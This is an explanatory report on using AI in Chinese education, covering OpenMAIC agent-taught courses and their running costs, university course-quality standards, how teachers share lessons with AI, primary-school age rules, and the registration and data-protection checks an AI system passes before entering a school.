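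The teacher can edit the outline before the software makes the scenes. Missing ideas are easiest to add at this stage, because no slides or scripts depend on the outline yet. If the teacher enters only a topic, the lesson's content comes from the model, so a university course should start from material that its teachers have approved.

For each slide, the software produces the visible page, a script for the AI teacher, and cues for when the teacher should point at something or draw on the whiteboard. There are 21 types of action, including speech, a spotlight and a laser pointer. For the simulation, the model writes a small web page. In this lesson, the learner could make a curve more complicated and watch it fit the old data better and the new data worse.

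The quizzes can include single-choice, multiple-choice and short-answer questions, and AI marks them. Short answers need the most checking, because a lenient marker might accept one that uses familiar words but gets the idea backwards, such as "overfitting means too much data". The teacher should test the marker with several such answers before the course opens.

When the learner starts the class, the software plays the prepared script until the learner asks a question or a discussion begins, then switches to live interaction. After each contribution, a director program chooses which agent speaks next. Suppose the learner asks why they can't just train the model for longer. The director could choose the AI teacher, which explains that longer training can make overfitting worse, and then an AI classmate, which asks how anyone would notice the problem.

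A MOOC has to be open to anyone, so putting a lesson on a university's server is not enough. By default, the packaged version of OpenMAIC accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and all its users share one library. If the university opens this version to a network without an access code, anyone who can reach the server can change or delete every course. A public course therefore needs individual accounts. The project also has a hosted website that needs no installation, and Hong Kong Metropolitan University's user guide explains how to make, study and export a lesson there.

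The university should also check which edition it is getting. The original has had the MIT licence since June and is free for commercial use. DeepWit's *OpenMAIC*, a modified edition from the spring, still has the stricter AGPL licence, which requires anyone who changes the software and offers it as an online service to offer users its source code.

### Comparing the two routes

| | Upgraded course | Agent-taught course |
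|---|---|---|
| Teacher's time | Mainly checking the graph and exercises, if good videos exist | Mainly checking scripts, scenes and questions |
| AI cost per learner | Low, because the assistant runs only when a learner asks | Higher, because agents contribute to every lesson |
| Control of errors | Teachers can check everything except the assistant's answers | Teachers can check the script but not the live discussion |
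| Updating | A changed lecture needs new filming or a digital presenter | A teacher can edit one scene and make new narration |

An agent-taught course can contain many more errors than one in which an assistant only answers questions. The chip maker AMD, which works with the OpenMAIC team, reports that 319 students completed a two-month agent-taught course at Tsinghua. If 319 students each asked an assistant 60 questions, it would write about 19,000 answers. If they each took 30 agent-taught lessons with 20 agent turns per lesson, the agents would write about 191,000 turns. At an error rate of 1%, the assistant would make about 190 errors and the agents about 1,900.

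Subject experts regularly monitored the AI teachers' output in the Tsinghua trials. A larger course would have to rely on checking samples and reviewing complaints, as with a textbook assistant. The developer has to decide whether to let simulated classmates make mistakes. A wrong suggestion can start a good discussion, but only if the AI teacher reliably corrects it.

Simulated learners may help find problems before the course opens. *Student Development Agent* uses MAIC as a test case for predicting how students will develop. Testing this way costs little and harms nobody, but a language model playing a confused student may be confused in different ways from a real student.

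An agent-taught lesson is easier to edit than a video, and OpenMAIC has an undo function for whole courses. Maintaining the software takes more work. THU-MAIC lists 16 releases between 27 August and 24 November 2026. Six included security fixes, and three could not be reversed in at least some installations. A university without technical staff would struggle to keep up and would probably do better with a hosted service.

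Teachers can export a lesson, including its narration, quizzes and simulations, as a single file that plays offline. This would suit a college with a poor connection. The file would presumably lack the live discussion, which needs a language model, and copies already downloaded will not receive corrections.

A team can also combine the two routes. OpenMAIC can import existing PowerPoint slides and use recorded lectures as source material. A university with a good MOOC could keep its filmed lectures and add agents only to the topics where many learners get stuck. This limits the cost and the amount of unchecked text, and is probably the best starting point for most universities. A university that has no existing MOOC, or is teaching a subject that changes every few months, has more reason to start with agents.

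### What an agent-taught course costs to run

BestHub's *How OpenMAIC Turns Any Topic into a Fully Interactive AI Classroom* repeats a claim that the system costs a thousandth as much to operate as a traditional MOOC, because it needs no live instructors or filming. BestHub shows no calculation, and the reasoning is weak. Ordinary MOOCs don't have live instructors either, and filming is a one-off expense. Once the videos exist, an extra viewer costs almost nothing, whereas an agent-taught class needs new computation for every exchange with each learner.

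A better estimate starts from tokens, the short pieces of text by which suppliers charge for language models. A token is often a word or part of one. The cost is:

(tokens read × price for reading) + (tokens written × price for writing)

The OpenMAIC guide gives no token counts, so the counts used here are assumptions. The prices are round numbers for a cheap model, at 2 yuan per million tokens read and 8 yuan per million written. A buyer should replace these figures with the supplier's current prices and token counts from a trial lesson.

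Suppose the course has 30 lessons with 12 scenes each. The model reads 30,000 tokens and writes 2,000 for each outline, and reads 8,000 and writes 3,000 for each scene. In class, each learner gets 20 agent turns per lesson. The director and the speaking agent together read 10,000 tokens and write 250 per turn. For comparison, the assistant in an upgraded course reads 6,000 tokens and writes 300 for each of a learner's 60 questions.

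| | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the agent-taught course once | 3.78 million | 1.14 million | 16.7 yuan |
| One learner in the agent-taught course | 6 million | 0.15 million | 13.2 yuan |
| One learner in the upgraded course | 0.36 million | 0.018 million | 0.9 yuan |

Generating the text of the whole course costs little more than teaching one person. Even generating everything three times costs only about 50 yuan. Checking it costs far more. If a teacher spends ten minutes on each of the 360 scenes, the work takes 60 hours and costs 12,000 yuan at 200 yuan an hour.

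The cost per learner therefore depends heavily on enrolment. With 319 learners, checking adds about 38 yuan to each learner's 13 yuan of AI use. With 10,000 learners, it adds just over 1 yuan, and the conversations, at 132,000 yuan, make up most of the total. A model that costs ten times as much would raise the cost of the conversations to 1.32 million yuan. An open course has no natural limit on enrolment, so the university needs a spending cap or a limit on turns before it opens the course to the public.

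Input text accounts for 12 of the 13.2 yuan per learner, because the agents need the lesson and the earlier conversation at every turn. Shorter answers would save very little. Sending the agents less of the earlier conversation would save more, as would the discount some suppliers offer for text the model has recently processed.

The estimate covers text only. THU-MAIC recommends also turning on generated pictures, narration, video clips and web search, all of which can cost extra. The team can make most of the pictures and the scripted narration once and reuse them, but the system has to generate a new spoken reply to each learner's question. Servers, technical staff and help for learners also add to the cost.

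### When a course counts as finished

A supplier will want to be paid when the course is complete, so the university has to define "complete" in advance. Two university standards define it in very different ways.

*FD-QM 高等教育智慧课程质量标准及注释（第三版）* (Fudan University's teaching development centre, 2025) gives reviewers a list of criteria worth one to three points each. Fudan has developed the standard since 2015 with QM, an outside course-quality organisation. It covers smart courses that combine online and classroom teaching, though Fudan considers many of the criteria suitable for MOOCs too.

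Most of the criteria closest to learning are worth three points. Reviewers check that at least 80% of the learning objectives are measurable. "Identify overfitting from a chart of a model's errors" qualifies because a learner can visibly do it, while "understand overfitting" is too vague. Tests must also match the objectives. Fudan's example of a mismatch is a course that aims to teach persuasive writing but tests students with multiple-choice questions.

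Fudan's reviewers also judge whether the technology suits the aims of the course. A tool for memorising vocabulary does not earn the points in a course on critical thinking, however well it works. An automatic score is not enough feedback, because learners need to know which answers were wrong and why.

Some other criteria only require that something exists. Reviewers check that a course has rules and that its teachers have a plan for giving feedback, but they do not judge the content of the rules or the quality of the feedback. A teacher's online introduction is worth one point.

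Zhongnan's standard, which cites the April plan among its sources, is closer to a builder's specification. A smart course must have a knowledge base, an AI teaching assistant, question answering, automatic assessment and recommended learning paths. The supplier must hand over the graph data, the AI tools, the contents of the knowledge base, the materials for building the agents, and a working website or link. With these, the university has a better chance of moving the course to another supplier.

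| Requirement | Standard | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|
| At least 80% of objectives are measurable | Fudan | Someone could test the learning |
| Tests match the objectives | Fudan | The course has a suitable test, whatever the results |
| Feedback explains mistakes | Fudan | Learners can find out what went wrong |
| The course uses up-to-date technology | Fudan | Recent tools are present |
| The course has an assistant and recommended paths | Zhongnan | The functions are present |
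| Every knowledge point links to material | Zhongnan | The links exist, though the material may be poor |
| A teacher confirms the graph and AI-written text | Zhongnan | A person has checked them |
| Subtitles have at most 1% errors | Zhongnan | The subtitles are accurate |

Neither standard sets a minimum for what students must learn. The Fudan standard focuses on course design and does not cover how well the teaching works in practice, so a course could in principle get full marks before anyone enrols. The Zhongnan standard requires the AI tools to help students understand the material but gives no way to measure this.

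Zhongnan's treatment of errors is uneven too. The university limits mistakes in subtitles to 1% but sets no maximum for wrong answers from the AI assistant, which could mislead learners much more seriously. It only requires technical measures to keep the answers correct, professional and within the rules.

One required function, offering material that suits each student's "learning style", may not be worth paying for. Zhongnan asks for it, and Fudan mentions learning styles in an example of good practice. But psychologists have found little evidence that matching lessons to a style, such as visual or verbal, improves results. Adjusting lessons to what a learner already knows, which the exercise data can show directly, is much better supported.

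A university could use Zhongnan's list to check what the supplier delivers and Fudan's criteria to check the design. It should add a maximum error rate for the assistant, measured on questions written by its own teachers. It should also withhold final approval until a first group of learners has taken a test before and after the course.

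## How a teacher and an AI system share a lesson

AI agents can give most of the lectures in a MOOC, but in a school the teacher stays in charge of the lesson and gives the AI system particular jobs, such as drafting or marking exercises. The Chinese Ministry of Education and the other four bodies list these jobs for before, during and after class in clause 7 of the April 2026 plan. They say the purpose is to reduce teachers' workload and make teaching more efficient. The clause doesn't specify who decides when the teacher and the software disagree.

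The ministry had already set out how teachers and AI should divide the work in its guidelines for teachers, *教师生成式人工智能应用指引*, which Sichuan University's library says were released on 28 November 2025. Under the guidelines, the teacher leads and AI only assists. Teachers must check the facts, values and suitability of AI material before using it, and they may not leave moral guidance or emotional support to software. In February 2026, Xiamen's education bureau gave its teachers the same list of AI uses as the guidelines.

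Zhou Dawang called the new arrangement teaching by "teacher, machine and student". Su and colleagues explain it as a change from a two-sided relationship to a three-sided one, with new links between the teacher and the AI system and between the AI system and the pupil. A teacher can check AI-made exercises the evening before a lesson. Mistakes are harder to catch while pupils are working with AI in class, because the teacher is usually busy with someone else.

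Most accounts of these lessons come from state media, local governments or the schools themselves, and officials picked the cases in Beijing's July 2025 collection as models. These accounts help show how teachers divide the work with AI, but they are poor evidence of better learning because the news reports don't compare the classes with similar ones taught without AI.

### Before class

At Beijing No. 13 Secondary School, the AI agent uses each pupil's recent class participation, homework and quiz results, according to Xinhua. It drafts question sets for different levels and individual homework, and identifies gaps that many pupils share. The teacher decides which gaps deserve lesson time.

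The teacher has to know what the data measure to decide well. Homework is probably the least reliable part, because many pupils now use AI at home. A pupil with perfect homework and poor quiz results may have used AI for the homework. An agent that averages the two will set questions that are too hard, and the teacher will notice when the pupil can't start the first one.

The opposite mistake, placing a pupil too low, is easier to miss because the pupil gets only easy questions, answers them correctly and never has a chance to show more. Teachers can guard against this by ending each set with one question from the next level. This check will matter more if schools build the student profiles in clause 12, since a low rating could then follow a pupil from year to year. Teachers can also ignore some of the system's output, such as pupils' learning styles. A 2025 reference framework includes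 identifying them among teachers' uses of AI, but they have little value for planning lessons.

Kang Lifei, who teaches science at a rural school in Hebei, described using AI to draft materials in an October 2026 article in China Education Daily. Kang tells the AI system about the class and asks for three levels of task on the same topic. At the first level, everyone does the experiment and records the result. At the second, pupils compare variables and look for causes, and at the third, they design something of their own using farmland or everyday tools. For a lesson on roots, AI helped Kang turn the topic into a question that village children could investigate: why do crops grow better after deep ploughing?

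Kang then selects, changes and deletes tasks. Kang can easily spot on paper a task that needs equipment the school doesn't have, but may not notice that a task is the wrong difficulty until class, when half the group has finished and the other half hasn't begun.

Zhang Meiya, a teacher at No. 13, prepared a lesson on citizens' rights and responsibilities by using AI to turn abstract content into cases about smart-home privacy disputes and fake news made with AI. A teacher doing this has to check the law in each case and whether the case is real. If it isn't, the teacher should tell the class before a pupil asks where it happened. The ministry's guidelines also require the school's management to review AI material on ethnicity, religion or ideology, which includes material for some civics lessons.

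Clause 7 also covers rehearsing a lesson with AI, which can, for instance, play a pupil who asks awkward questions. Teachers at a rural primary school in Huining, Gansu, did much of their rehearsal without AI before a series of lessons on local Red Army history. Yin Xiaojun and Wang Shuangping reported in November 2026 that the teachers walked the route, visited older residents, compared AI tools, wrote an illustrated guide and ran two trial rounds. The first lesson design concentrated too much on technical training, so the teachers changed it to let pupils hear the stories first and learn each tool when they needed it.

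### In class

The simplest use of AI during a lesson is to collect answers from everyone at once. At Miaoqiao Primary School in Fuyang, Anhui, pupils answer on tablets during a lesson on a Tang dynasty poem. The teacher, Liu Qian, sees the main views and the unusual ones and uses them to choose what to explain, according to Liu Yinyan and Wang Zhipeng. At a small school in Wencheng, Zhejiang, the teacher can also see every step of each pupil's working in a quiz, according to the county's propaganda office in an article on Xinhua's Zhejiang site. The office says the system clearly improved pupils' thinking after three months but gives no test results.

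The steps matter because pupils can reach the same wrong answer in different ways. Before explaining again, the teacher should read two or three pupils' working. If the explanation addresses the wrong cause, pupils will make the same mistakes on the next question.

Teachers should check simulations differently, by trying the exact values planned for the lesson. For example, Qixi Township Central School, in the mountains of Kaihua county in Zhejiang, has an iFlytek AI blackboard that draws function graphs and moving geometric figures on request. A badly chosen scale can make a curve look like a straight line. Pupils may not notice the fault, but more often they discover it later, when their own drawings don't match the screen.

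The Kaihua school has six classes and 72 pupils, about 12 to a class. People's Daily reports that the school joined a provincial AI project for small schools in autumn 2025, and that the project gave pupils in years 4 to 6 their own devices. In one of the school's own courses, each child hangs a QR code on a favourite tree, and the code links to a record of the child's life and growth. A photograph in *More educators embrace AI as a teaching aid* (Zou, 2026) shows pupils there in a Chinese lesson with an AI assistant called Qian Xiaowa. A teacher with 12 pupils can read everything they write, so faster marking helps less there than in a class of 45. The school probably gains more from materials and demonstrations that a small staff could not make alone. The published accounts do not include results.

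AI reduces waiting most when it gives feedback on writing. Wu Mian, who teaches Chinese at Hangzhou's Shengli Experimental School, could comment on only three to five pupils' pieces during a lesson. The others had to wait until the next day, and by then they had lost interest. Hangzhou Daily reported in July 2026 that Wu had used a language model to make a web page that produces comments in under ten seconds. In the lesson the newspaper described, pupils made up new uses for a character's very long beard. The software's feedback praised one pupil's imagination and suggested adding that a little boy in the story finds the beard so strong that he jumps for joy. The pupil revised his piece, and his score rose by two stars.

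The gain in stars is weak evidence that he had learned to write better, because the software supplied the idea and then gave marks for it. A teacher can check for this by reading several revised stories together. If four characters jump for joy, some of the ideas came from the AI system. It would be better for the software to ask what the character did next and let the child answer. The teacher also needs to decide whether to show scores on the big screen at the front, where the Hangzhou class could see everyone's progress.

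### After class

Dong Yue, who teaches programming at Beijing No. 35 High School, used to read each pupil's code line by line. Dong told Xinhua that an AI agent now makes the first assessment very quickly, which leaves more time to plan lessons and help individual pupils. Xinhua gives no figure for the time saved. The teacher still has to decide whether a working program is also clear and whether the pupil can explain it, and a short conversation about one line of the code is a good test of both.

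Essays and mathematical reasoning are harder for software to mark than code. Xinhua reports that current systems can misjudge some kinds of writing, such as travel essays, and have trouble assessing pupils' reasoning in some mathematics problems. The ministry's guidelines let AI mark questions with fixed answers and make a first assessment of an essay or report, but they forbid teachers to treat its assessment of essays, artwork or open-ended tasks as final. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Education Experiment* reports that pilot schools already use AI to grade children's art.

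A pupil who loses marks for using an unusual method to reach the right answer will probably complain, but one who gets full marks for faulty reasoning won't. Teachers therefore need to check work that the software has marked as correct as well as work it has marked as wrong.

The official documents seem to conflict on tutoring after class. The five bodies promote AI that answers pupils' questions, while the Chinese Ministry of Education's *Guide to Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Primary and Secondary Schools* (2025) prohibits teachers from using AI directly to answer them. Yet the same guide suggests AI "digital teachers" for areas that are short of staff, with a person handling difficult questions. The prohibition is probably aimed at teachers who pass on a chatbot's answer without reading it. A school can follow both documents if the teacher chooses the tool, reads a sample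 of its answers and takes over the difficult questions. Teachers will often be able to spot wrong advice the next morning, when several pupils make the same new mistake.

The last job is reviewing the lesson. At Miaoqiao, teachers discuss participation and the share of correct answers, and one teacher at the Hangzhou school wrote standards for an AI agent that assesses lesson records. Software can count how often pupils speak, but a lesson with 30 one-word answers may be worse than one with five good explanations, so the teacher and colleagues have to interpret the numbers. Schools should also agree on who may see them, because they can be used to monitor staff as well as to improve lessons.

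### A 40-minute lesson for 45 pupils

In this illustrative lesson, all times and pupil numbers are assumed. A first-year junior high school class is learning to clear denominators. The main question is the equation from the digital textbook chapter, (x + 1)/2 − (x − 1)/3 = 1, whose solution is x = 1.

| Minutes | Pupils | AI system | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Answer two review questions aloud | Not in use | Listens for gaps from the last lesson |
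| 4–10 | Follow an example on the board | Not in use | Explains why both sides need multiplying |
| 10–14 | Solve the main question on tablets | Groups the answers by likely mistake | Watches who hasn't started |
| 14–16 | Compare working with a neighbour, tablets closed | Shows the groups to the teacher | Reads some of the working and chooses what to explain again |
| 16–22 | Put their answers back into the equation | Not in use | Leads the correction on the board |
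| 22–30 | Do one of three practice sets on tablets | Checks answers and gives hints that the teacher has approved | Works with four pupils, about two minutes each |
| 30–36 | Find the error in a printed solution written by AI | Not in use | Asks pairs to justify what they found |
| 36–40 | Solve one equation on a paper slip | Not in use | Collects the slips |

The pupils use tablets for 12 minutes, the most that the screen-time limit allows if the school applies it to each lesson.

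At minute 14, 26 pupils have the right answer. Nine have −4, a sign that they forgot to multiply the right-hand side, and six have 5, which suggests a mistake with the brackets. The software can't classify the other four answers. The teacher reads the working of two pupils with −4 and finds that one did forget the right-hand side, while the other copied from a neighbour. The teacher explains the right-hand side again to everyone and keeps the pupil who copied in mind for the practice period.

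When the nine pupils who answered −4 put it back into the equation, the left side comes to 1/6 instead of 1, so they can see that something is wrong. For pupils who answered 5, the left side comes to 5/3. During practice, one problem set deals with the right-hand side, one deals with brackets, and one has harder equations for pupils who were right the first time. The teacher works with the four pupils whose answers the software couldn't classify.

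The teacher also works for 45 minutes outside the lesson:

| When | Job | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Read the AI summary of recent work and compare it with a few notebooks | 5 |
| Before | Work through the 12 practice questions and replace weak ones | 10 |
| Before | Try everything on a tablet and print paper copies | 5 |
| After | Scan the 45 slips | 5 |
| After | Read 20 of the slips | 10 |
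| After | Check and approve the homework | 5 |
| After | Review what to change next time | 5 |

The paper copies are for a network failure. The ministry's guidelines require teachers to rehearse their use of AI and have an alternative ready.

The 20 slips include nine that the software marks wrong, five that it can't read or judge, and six of the 31 that it marks correct. Reading them takes 10 minutes at half a minute each, or 15 with the scanning. Reading all 45 without AI would take 22.5 minutes, so using the software saves 7.5 minutes. If one of the six turns out to be wrong, the teacher should read the remaining 25, which brings the total to 27.5 minutes, five more than without AI.

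If the software has wrongly passed three of the 31 slips, a random sample of six will miss all three about half the time. The teacher should check different pupils after each lesson, so that one child's faulty method doesn't go unnoticed for weeks.

In this example, AI helps most at minute 14, when the teacher learns that nine pupils seem to share a mistake and can correct it before they practise it at home. It saves the teacher little time on marking.

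### The age rules and primary classes

A primary school would have to plan some of this differently. A steering committee of the ministry wrote the 2025 guide, which sets different limits for each stage of schooling:

| Stage | Rule for generative AI |
|---|---|
| Primary, years 1–6 | Pupils may not use open-ended content generation on their own. Teachers may use it as a classroom aid. |
| Junior high, years 7–9 | Pupils may, to a moderate extent, explore the logic of what AI has generated. |
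| Senior high, years 10–12 | Pupils may carry out exploratory learning that includes how the technology works. |

The task at minute 30, in which pupils look for the error in an AI solution, therefore suits junior high school well. A primary teacher could also generate a faulty solution and discuss it with the class, because the pupils wouldn't use the AI system themselves.

The primary-school rule bars homework that has a nine-year-old use a chatbot alone, whether to get a finished story or just ideas. It also bars free-choice periods in which pupils type whatever they like into a general chatbot while the teacher marks books. The guide doesn't define "open-ended", but an exercise program that chooses from a fixed set of questions presumably falls outside the ban. The ban is much more likely to cover a learning companion that holds free conversations, even if it was made for children.

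China Daily (2026) described the ban as covering the use of open-ended tools "for completing assignments", but the guide bans independent use for any purpose. The guidelines for teachers are broader than the guide in that they apply to generative AI in general. They prohibit independent use by primary pupils "in principle" and allow necessary use under the guidance of a teacher or guardian. A school that follows the guidelines' wording will also satisfy the guide on this point. Huanqiu reported that Beijing's 2024 guide requires a teacher's or parent's permission and guidance for all minors. That includes most pupils at No. 13 and No. 35.

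It is hard to decide what counts as "independently" in a large class. Early in 2025, before the ministry's guide came out, 41 sixth-year pupils in Nanjing used the chatbot Doubao to talk with a character from a novel, according to 李 (2025). Their teacher was in the room but could not have followed 41 conversations at once. Spending even one minute on each would have taken longer than the lesson. The guide allows some conversation, since it gives talking to characters in AI-made picture books as an example for younger pupils. One shared conversation on the big screen, or a few groups taking turns, would be much easier to supervise.

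The Huining lessons show how supervised use can work and where it can still go wrong. A boy visiting a museum asked his teacher what an old bell was for, and she encouraged him to find out with his tablet. He uploaded a photograph and told the AI tool that the Red Army had used the bell on the march. The tool replied that the bell had called soldiers to meetings and passed on signals. This may well be true, but the boy had already told the tool who used the bell and when, and Yin and Wang don't mention anyone checking the answer. Museum staff or a label could have quickly confirmed or corrected it, and the boy would also have learned how to check an AI answer.

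### Will pupils stop thinking for themselves?

Many children in China already use AI for homework. Zou (2026) reports in *Large number of Chinese students using AI tools, nationwide survey finds* that the China Youth and Children Research Center surveyed more than 8,500 pupils in the summer of 2025, and over 60% had used AI. Zou adds that 71% of "respondents" used it for homework, but this almost certainly means 71% of those who had used AI, since they were only a little over 60% of the sample. That makes it somewhat more than 40% of all pupils surveyed. The figure includes looking up information and finding ideas, so it doesn't measure how many pupils copy answers.

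Teng Jinru, the Nanjing teacher, feared that pupils would rely entirely on AI answers and lose the ability to think and write. But half of her class had not known how to write reading notes on *Robinson Crusoe* before she tried AI, so the older approach wasn't working well either. To guard against overreliance, she kept guiding pupils in the traditional way as they chose their material. Teachers in Huining held back their help and had pupils try to solve problems themselves. The head teacher, Wang Junxia, admits they are still working out how much help to hold back.

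The ministry's guidelines require pupils to declare where and how they used AI in their homework, and to hand in drafts and other working material for projects. These rules depend on pupils' honesty, so the paper slip at the end of the lesson is a useful extra check. If a pupil's homework is always right but their slips are usually wrong, the teacher should talk to them, whatever they declared. The ministry's November 2026 framework on AI literacy also requires local authorities to monitor regularly for misuse.

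### Will teachers lose skill?

Wu Chunhui, vice-principal of No. 13, argues that AI's errors strengthen the teacher's role. Liu Jizhong, the principal of No. 35, expects teachers to become designers of learning and gatekeepers for AI. Both run schools that Xinhua presents as successes, and neither offers evidence that teachers keep their skills. Kang's account is more persuasive on one point. Before AI, Kang relied on standard lesson plans because there was too little time to write better ones. Choosing and adapting AI drafts may take a teacher in that position more thought than the old routine did.

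Teachers at the Hangzhou school began learning about AI together in early 2025, in voluntary evening sessions, and made more than 20 simple tools that year. To write the instructions for a marking tool, a teacher has to decide what good work looks like.

The risk seems greatest for student teachers. Huawei, which has built an AI teaching practice platform, works with Zhejiang Normal University to bring AI into teacher training. Zou reports that the partnership cuts lesson preparation from days to hours. This would mostly save time for an experienced teacher, but a student teacher may learn to plan during those days. Training colleges could have students plan a lesson without AI first and then compare it with an AI draft, because new teachers without that practice may not recognise a poor draft.

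### Does AI reduce the work or just change it?

In May 2026, Zou reported on an assessment of 530,000 teachers in 19 provincial-level regions, the largest recent source on Chinese teachers. Only 3.41% had never used AI tools, and 14.77% used them every day. About a third used AI only for simple help, another third used it for particular parts of teaching, and fewer than 20% used it throughout the teaching process. Gansu's goal of human–machine teaching for practically all teachers by 2030 is therefore very ambitious, unless the province defines such teaching very loosely.

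In the same assessment, 81% of the teachers agreed that AI saves time preparing lessons, but this was their opinion, and Zou reports no measured hours. The figure also doesn't cover marking, checking or preparing devices. Nearly half wanted rules and ethical guidance on AI, which suggests that many are unsure what they may hand over to it.

Kenney reports in Schools Week on a YouGov survey of 1,033 British teachers for the education technology show BETT. Half said AI had cut their workload, but only a third said they worked fewer hours, and one in ten said it had increased their workload. Teachers may spend the time they save on other work, as Dong does with lesson planning and individual help, which can be good for pupils but doesn't shorten the teacher's day.

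Many Chinese teachers need a shorter day. Caixin Global (2026) reported on a survey of more than 81,000 educators by the magazine *The Educator*, which found exhaustion, lack of sleep and too much paperwork. An AI system that marks equations doesn't reduce the paperwork. The ministry's guidelines also suggest using AI for notices, meeting records and messages to parents. It may be better to start with these tasks, because a mistake in the minutes is easier to correct than a wrong mark.

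A school can test whether AI saves its teachers time. A few teachers could record how long their work takes for two weeks without the system and two weeks with it, teaching similar lessons and including the time spent on checking, scanning and technical problems. If the total doesn't fall, the school should keep the system only for tasks where it improves the teaching, such as showing a class's mistakes during the lesson.

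## Safety and data checks before an AI system enters a school

Before a school can try an AI system with pupils, the supplier has to register it with several government agencies, and the school has to approve it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, oversees algorithms and language models. The police oversee network security, and the education authorities oversee apps for schools. Most of these rules predate the April 2026 plan. In clause 16, the five bodies that issued the plan promise further checks for education, but few of the necessary standards existed by late 2026.

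### From the supplier's first registration to daily use

Suppose a company wants to sell a mathematics assistant to a junior high school in Beijing. It would normally meet the checks in this order:

| Step | Main rule | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier registers its website and obtains a security level for its system | Internet service rules and the Cybersecurity Law | The industry ministry's local offices and the police |
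| Supplier files its algorithm | Rules on recommendation algorithms (2022) and synthetic content (2023) | CAC |
| Supplier assesses the AI service's security and registers it | Generative AI measures (2023) | CAC |
| Supplier registers the education app | Ministry's app registration measures (2019) | Provincial education department, then the ministry |
| School approves the app and registers as a user | The same measures and local rules | District and city education authorities |
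| Supplier and school monitor the app in use | The same measures and the Personal Information Protection Law | Education authorities and CAC |

The CAC's checks apply to services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, as the law firm Han Kun (2026) explains in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*. In practice this includes public chatbots, but it is less clear whether it includes a program that only selects algebra exercises. A company that trains its own model files the model with the CAC, while one that connects an app to a model already on file usually needs only a simpler registration.

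AI that an organisation uses only internally falls outside the generative AI measures. A university that builds an assistant for its own staff may therefore have to do its own checks. Peking University's (2026) form for campus projects, *校内大模型项目登记表*, is a useful example. Project leaders record the underlying model's filing number, whether it comes from China or abroad, where it runs and whether minors use it.

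Beijing's rules on education apps, *北京市教育移动互联网应用程序备案实施细则*, show how the later steps work. The supplier must first have its website registration and security level. It declares the app's functions, intended users and the device permissions it requires on the ministry's registration form. The city's education commission checks the entry within ten working days and passes it to the ministry. If the ministry approves the app, the supplier receives a registration number, which it must display in the app.

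The school can then select the app in the same online system, but the selection first needs separate approval. Beijing's principle is "not necessary, not selected" (非必要、不选用). The school and its district both review the app, and the district's leaders decide collectively. They must normally consult users before requiring everyone to use an app that collects personal data on a large scale. An app that collects facial data also needs a scientific, ethical and security justification. Schools may not charge pupils for an approved app or link its use to marks.

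Once the app is in use, the district must watch for data leaks, improper charges and unapproved uses. The city publishes lists of approved and banned apps every six months. If a supplier breaks the rules and is slow to correct the problem, the ministry cancels the app's registration, and the supplier cannot apply again for six months.

Beijing's May 2026 list of registered apps gives each app's name, number, supplier, device type and operating system, but nothing about an AI model. The city's rules also don't require registration with the CAC before an app can be registered. If a homework app added a chatbot after registering, the supplier would have to report the change within ten working days, but a school could not tell from the list whether it had done so. The school should therefore also ask for the model's filing or registration number and look it up in the CAC's published lists.

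### The plan's safety clause

In clause 16, the five bodies call for security standards graded by type of application, but they do not define the grades. A sensible scheme would put a tool that draws geometry diagrams for teachers near the bottom and one that talks freely with eight-year-olds near the top.

The five bodies also want a stronger security review of education models, so that generated content is "positive, healthy, and oriented toward social good" in CSET's translation. They promise standards for assessing AI applications, covering algorithms, data, equipment and software together, and rules for AI products and devices on school premises. Other measures include registration, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response.

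The clause lists the harms that these measures should prevent: forgery and fraud, academic misconduct, exam-oriented "rat races" and leaks of private information. Security standards address some of these harms much better than others. Encryption and access controls can prevent leaks, but a secure exercise app can still intensify exam competition if parents buy it because their child's classmates have it. Guo Xiujing and Feng Hongrong (2026), in *迈向敏捷治理，构建基础教育人工智能应用分类分级治理体系*, note that some suppliers advertise their AI products as miracle tools for raising scores. In November, a ministry official warned schools not to turn the new AI literacy framework into another set of exam criteria, according to Xinhua. Limits on advertising and homework would probably do more to reduce exam competition than a security test.

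The graded standards do not seem to have come out by early December 2026. In July, Guo and Feng found no national rules for grading AI applications in schools and no clear standard for admitting them. Some schools had responded by banning AI altogether. The division of responsibility between the education, internet and market regulators was also unclear.

Several other documents cover parts of the clause:

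- **Models and applications.** The World Digital Education Alliance issued a framework for education models in 2025 and a standard for AI systems in education in 2026. Neither is a state standard, so a school that wants a supplier to follow them should write them into the contract.
- **General AI security.** The national cybersecurity standards committee circulated a draft guide, *人工智能应用安全指引 总则*, in January 2026. The ministry's information centre helped to write it, but it covers AI in every industry.
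- **Devices.** A national standard for mobile learning devices, GB/T 46348-2025, took effect around May 2026. It covers functions, eyesight and hearing, hardware and personal data. An August 2026 article on Sina called its requirements mandatory, but like the standards for digital textbooks it is only a recommended one.
- **Ethics.** Since March 2026, universities and companies that work on AI have had to set up ethics committees. Schools are not on Han Kun's list of the organisations covered, so a school would have to rely on the supplier's committee or create its own.

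For now, a school's easiest choice is a tool on the national platform, because the ministry's safety checks there include algorithm filing and security assessment, according to Chen Quan. The school would still have to approve its own use of the tool and protect its pupils' data.

### What a student profile contains

The five bodies call for student profiles built through big data analysis (clause 12). They also call for digital records, and for learning paths that adapt to each student's abilities, characteristics and interests (clause 6). They do not list the data to collect, but existing systems are a good guide to what it would include.

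| Kind of data | Examples |
|---|---|
| Identity | Name, school, class |
| Work | Homework, quiz answers, samples of calligraphy |
| Body and behaviour | Sprint times, movements, heart rate, participation in class |
| The software's conclusions | Interests, prior knowledge, ways of thinking |

The sports and calligraphy data come from a Shenyang primary school described in Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026). The conclusions come from the framework of AI uses that Xiamen gave its teachers in February.

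The software's conclusions about pupils need the most care. A parent can easily correct a wrong date of birth, but may never learn that a system has recorded a child as uninterested in science. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, people can ask to see and correct their data, and can demand an explanation when an automated decision significantly affects them. A school can honour these rights only if the supplier can show what a pupil's profile contains and how the software reached its conclusions. Guo and Feng say most schools and teachers cannot understand why an algorithm made a given recommendation.

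### The law for children under 14

Under the same law, all personal information about a child under 14 is sensitive, even a homework mark. Anyone who handles it must have a specific purpose, a strong need for the data, strict protection and special rules for handling children's data. They must also get a parent's or guardian's consent and assess the risks beforehand. For older pupils, a homework mark is normally ordinary personal data, but health and face data remain sensitive at any age. Pupils turn 14 midway through junior high school, so one class can include pupils on both sides of the cut-off. It would be simpler for a school to give the whole class the stricter protection.

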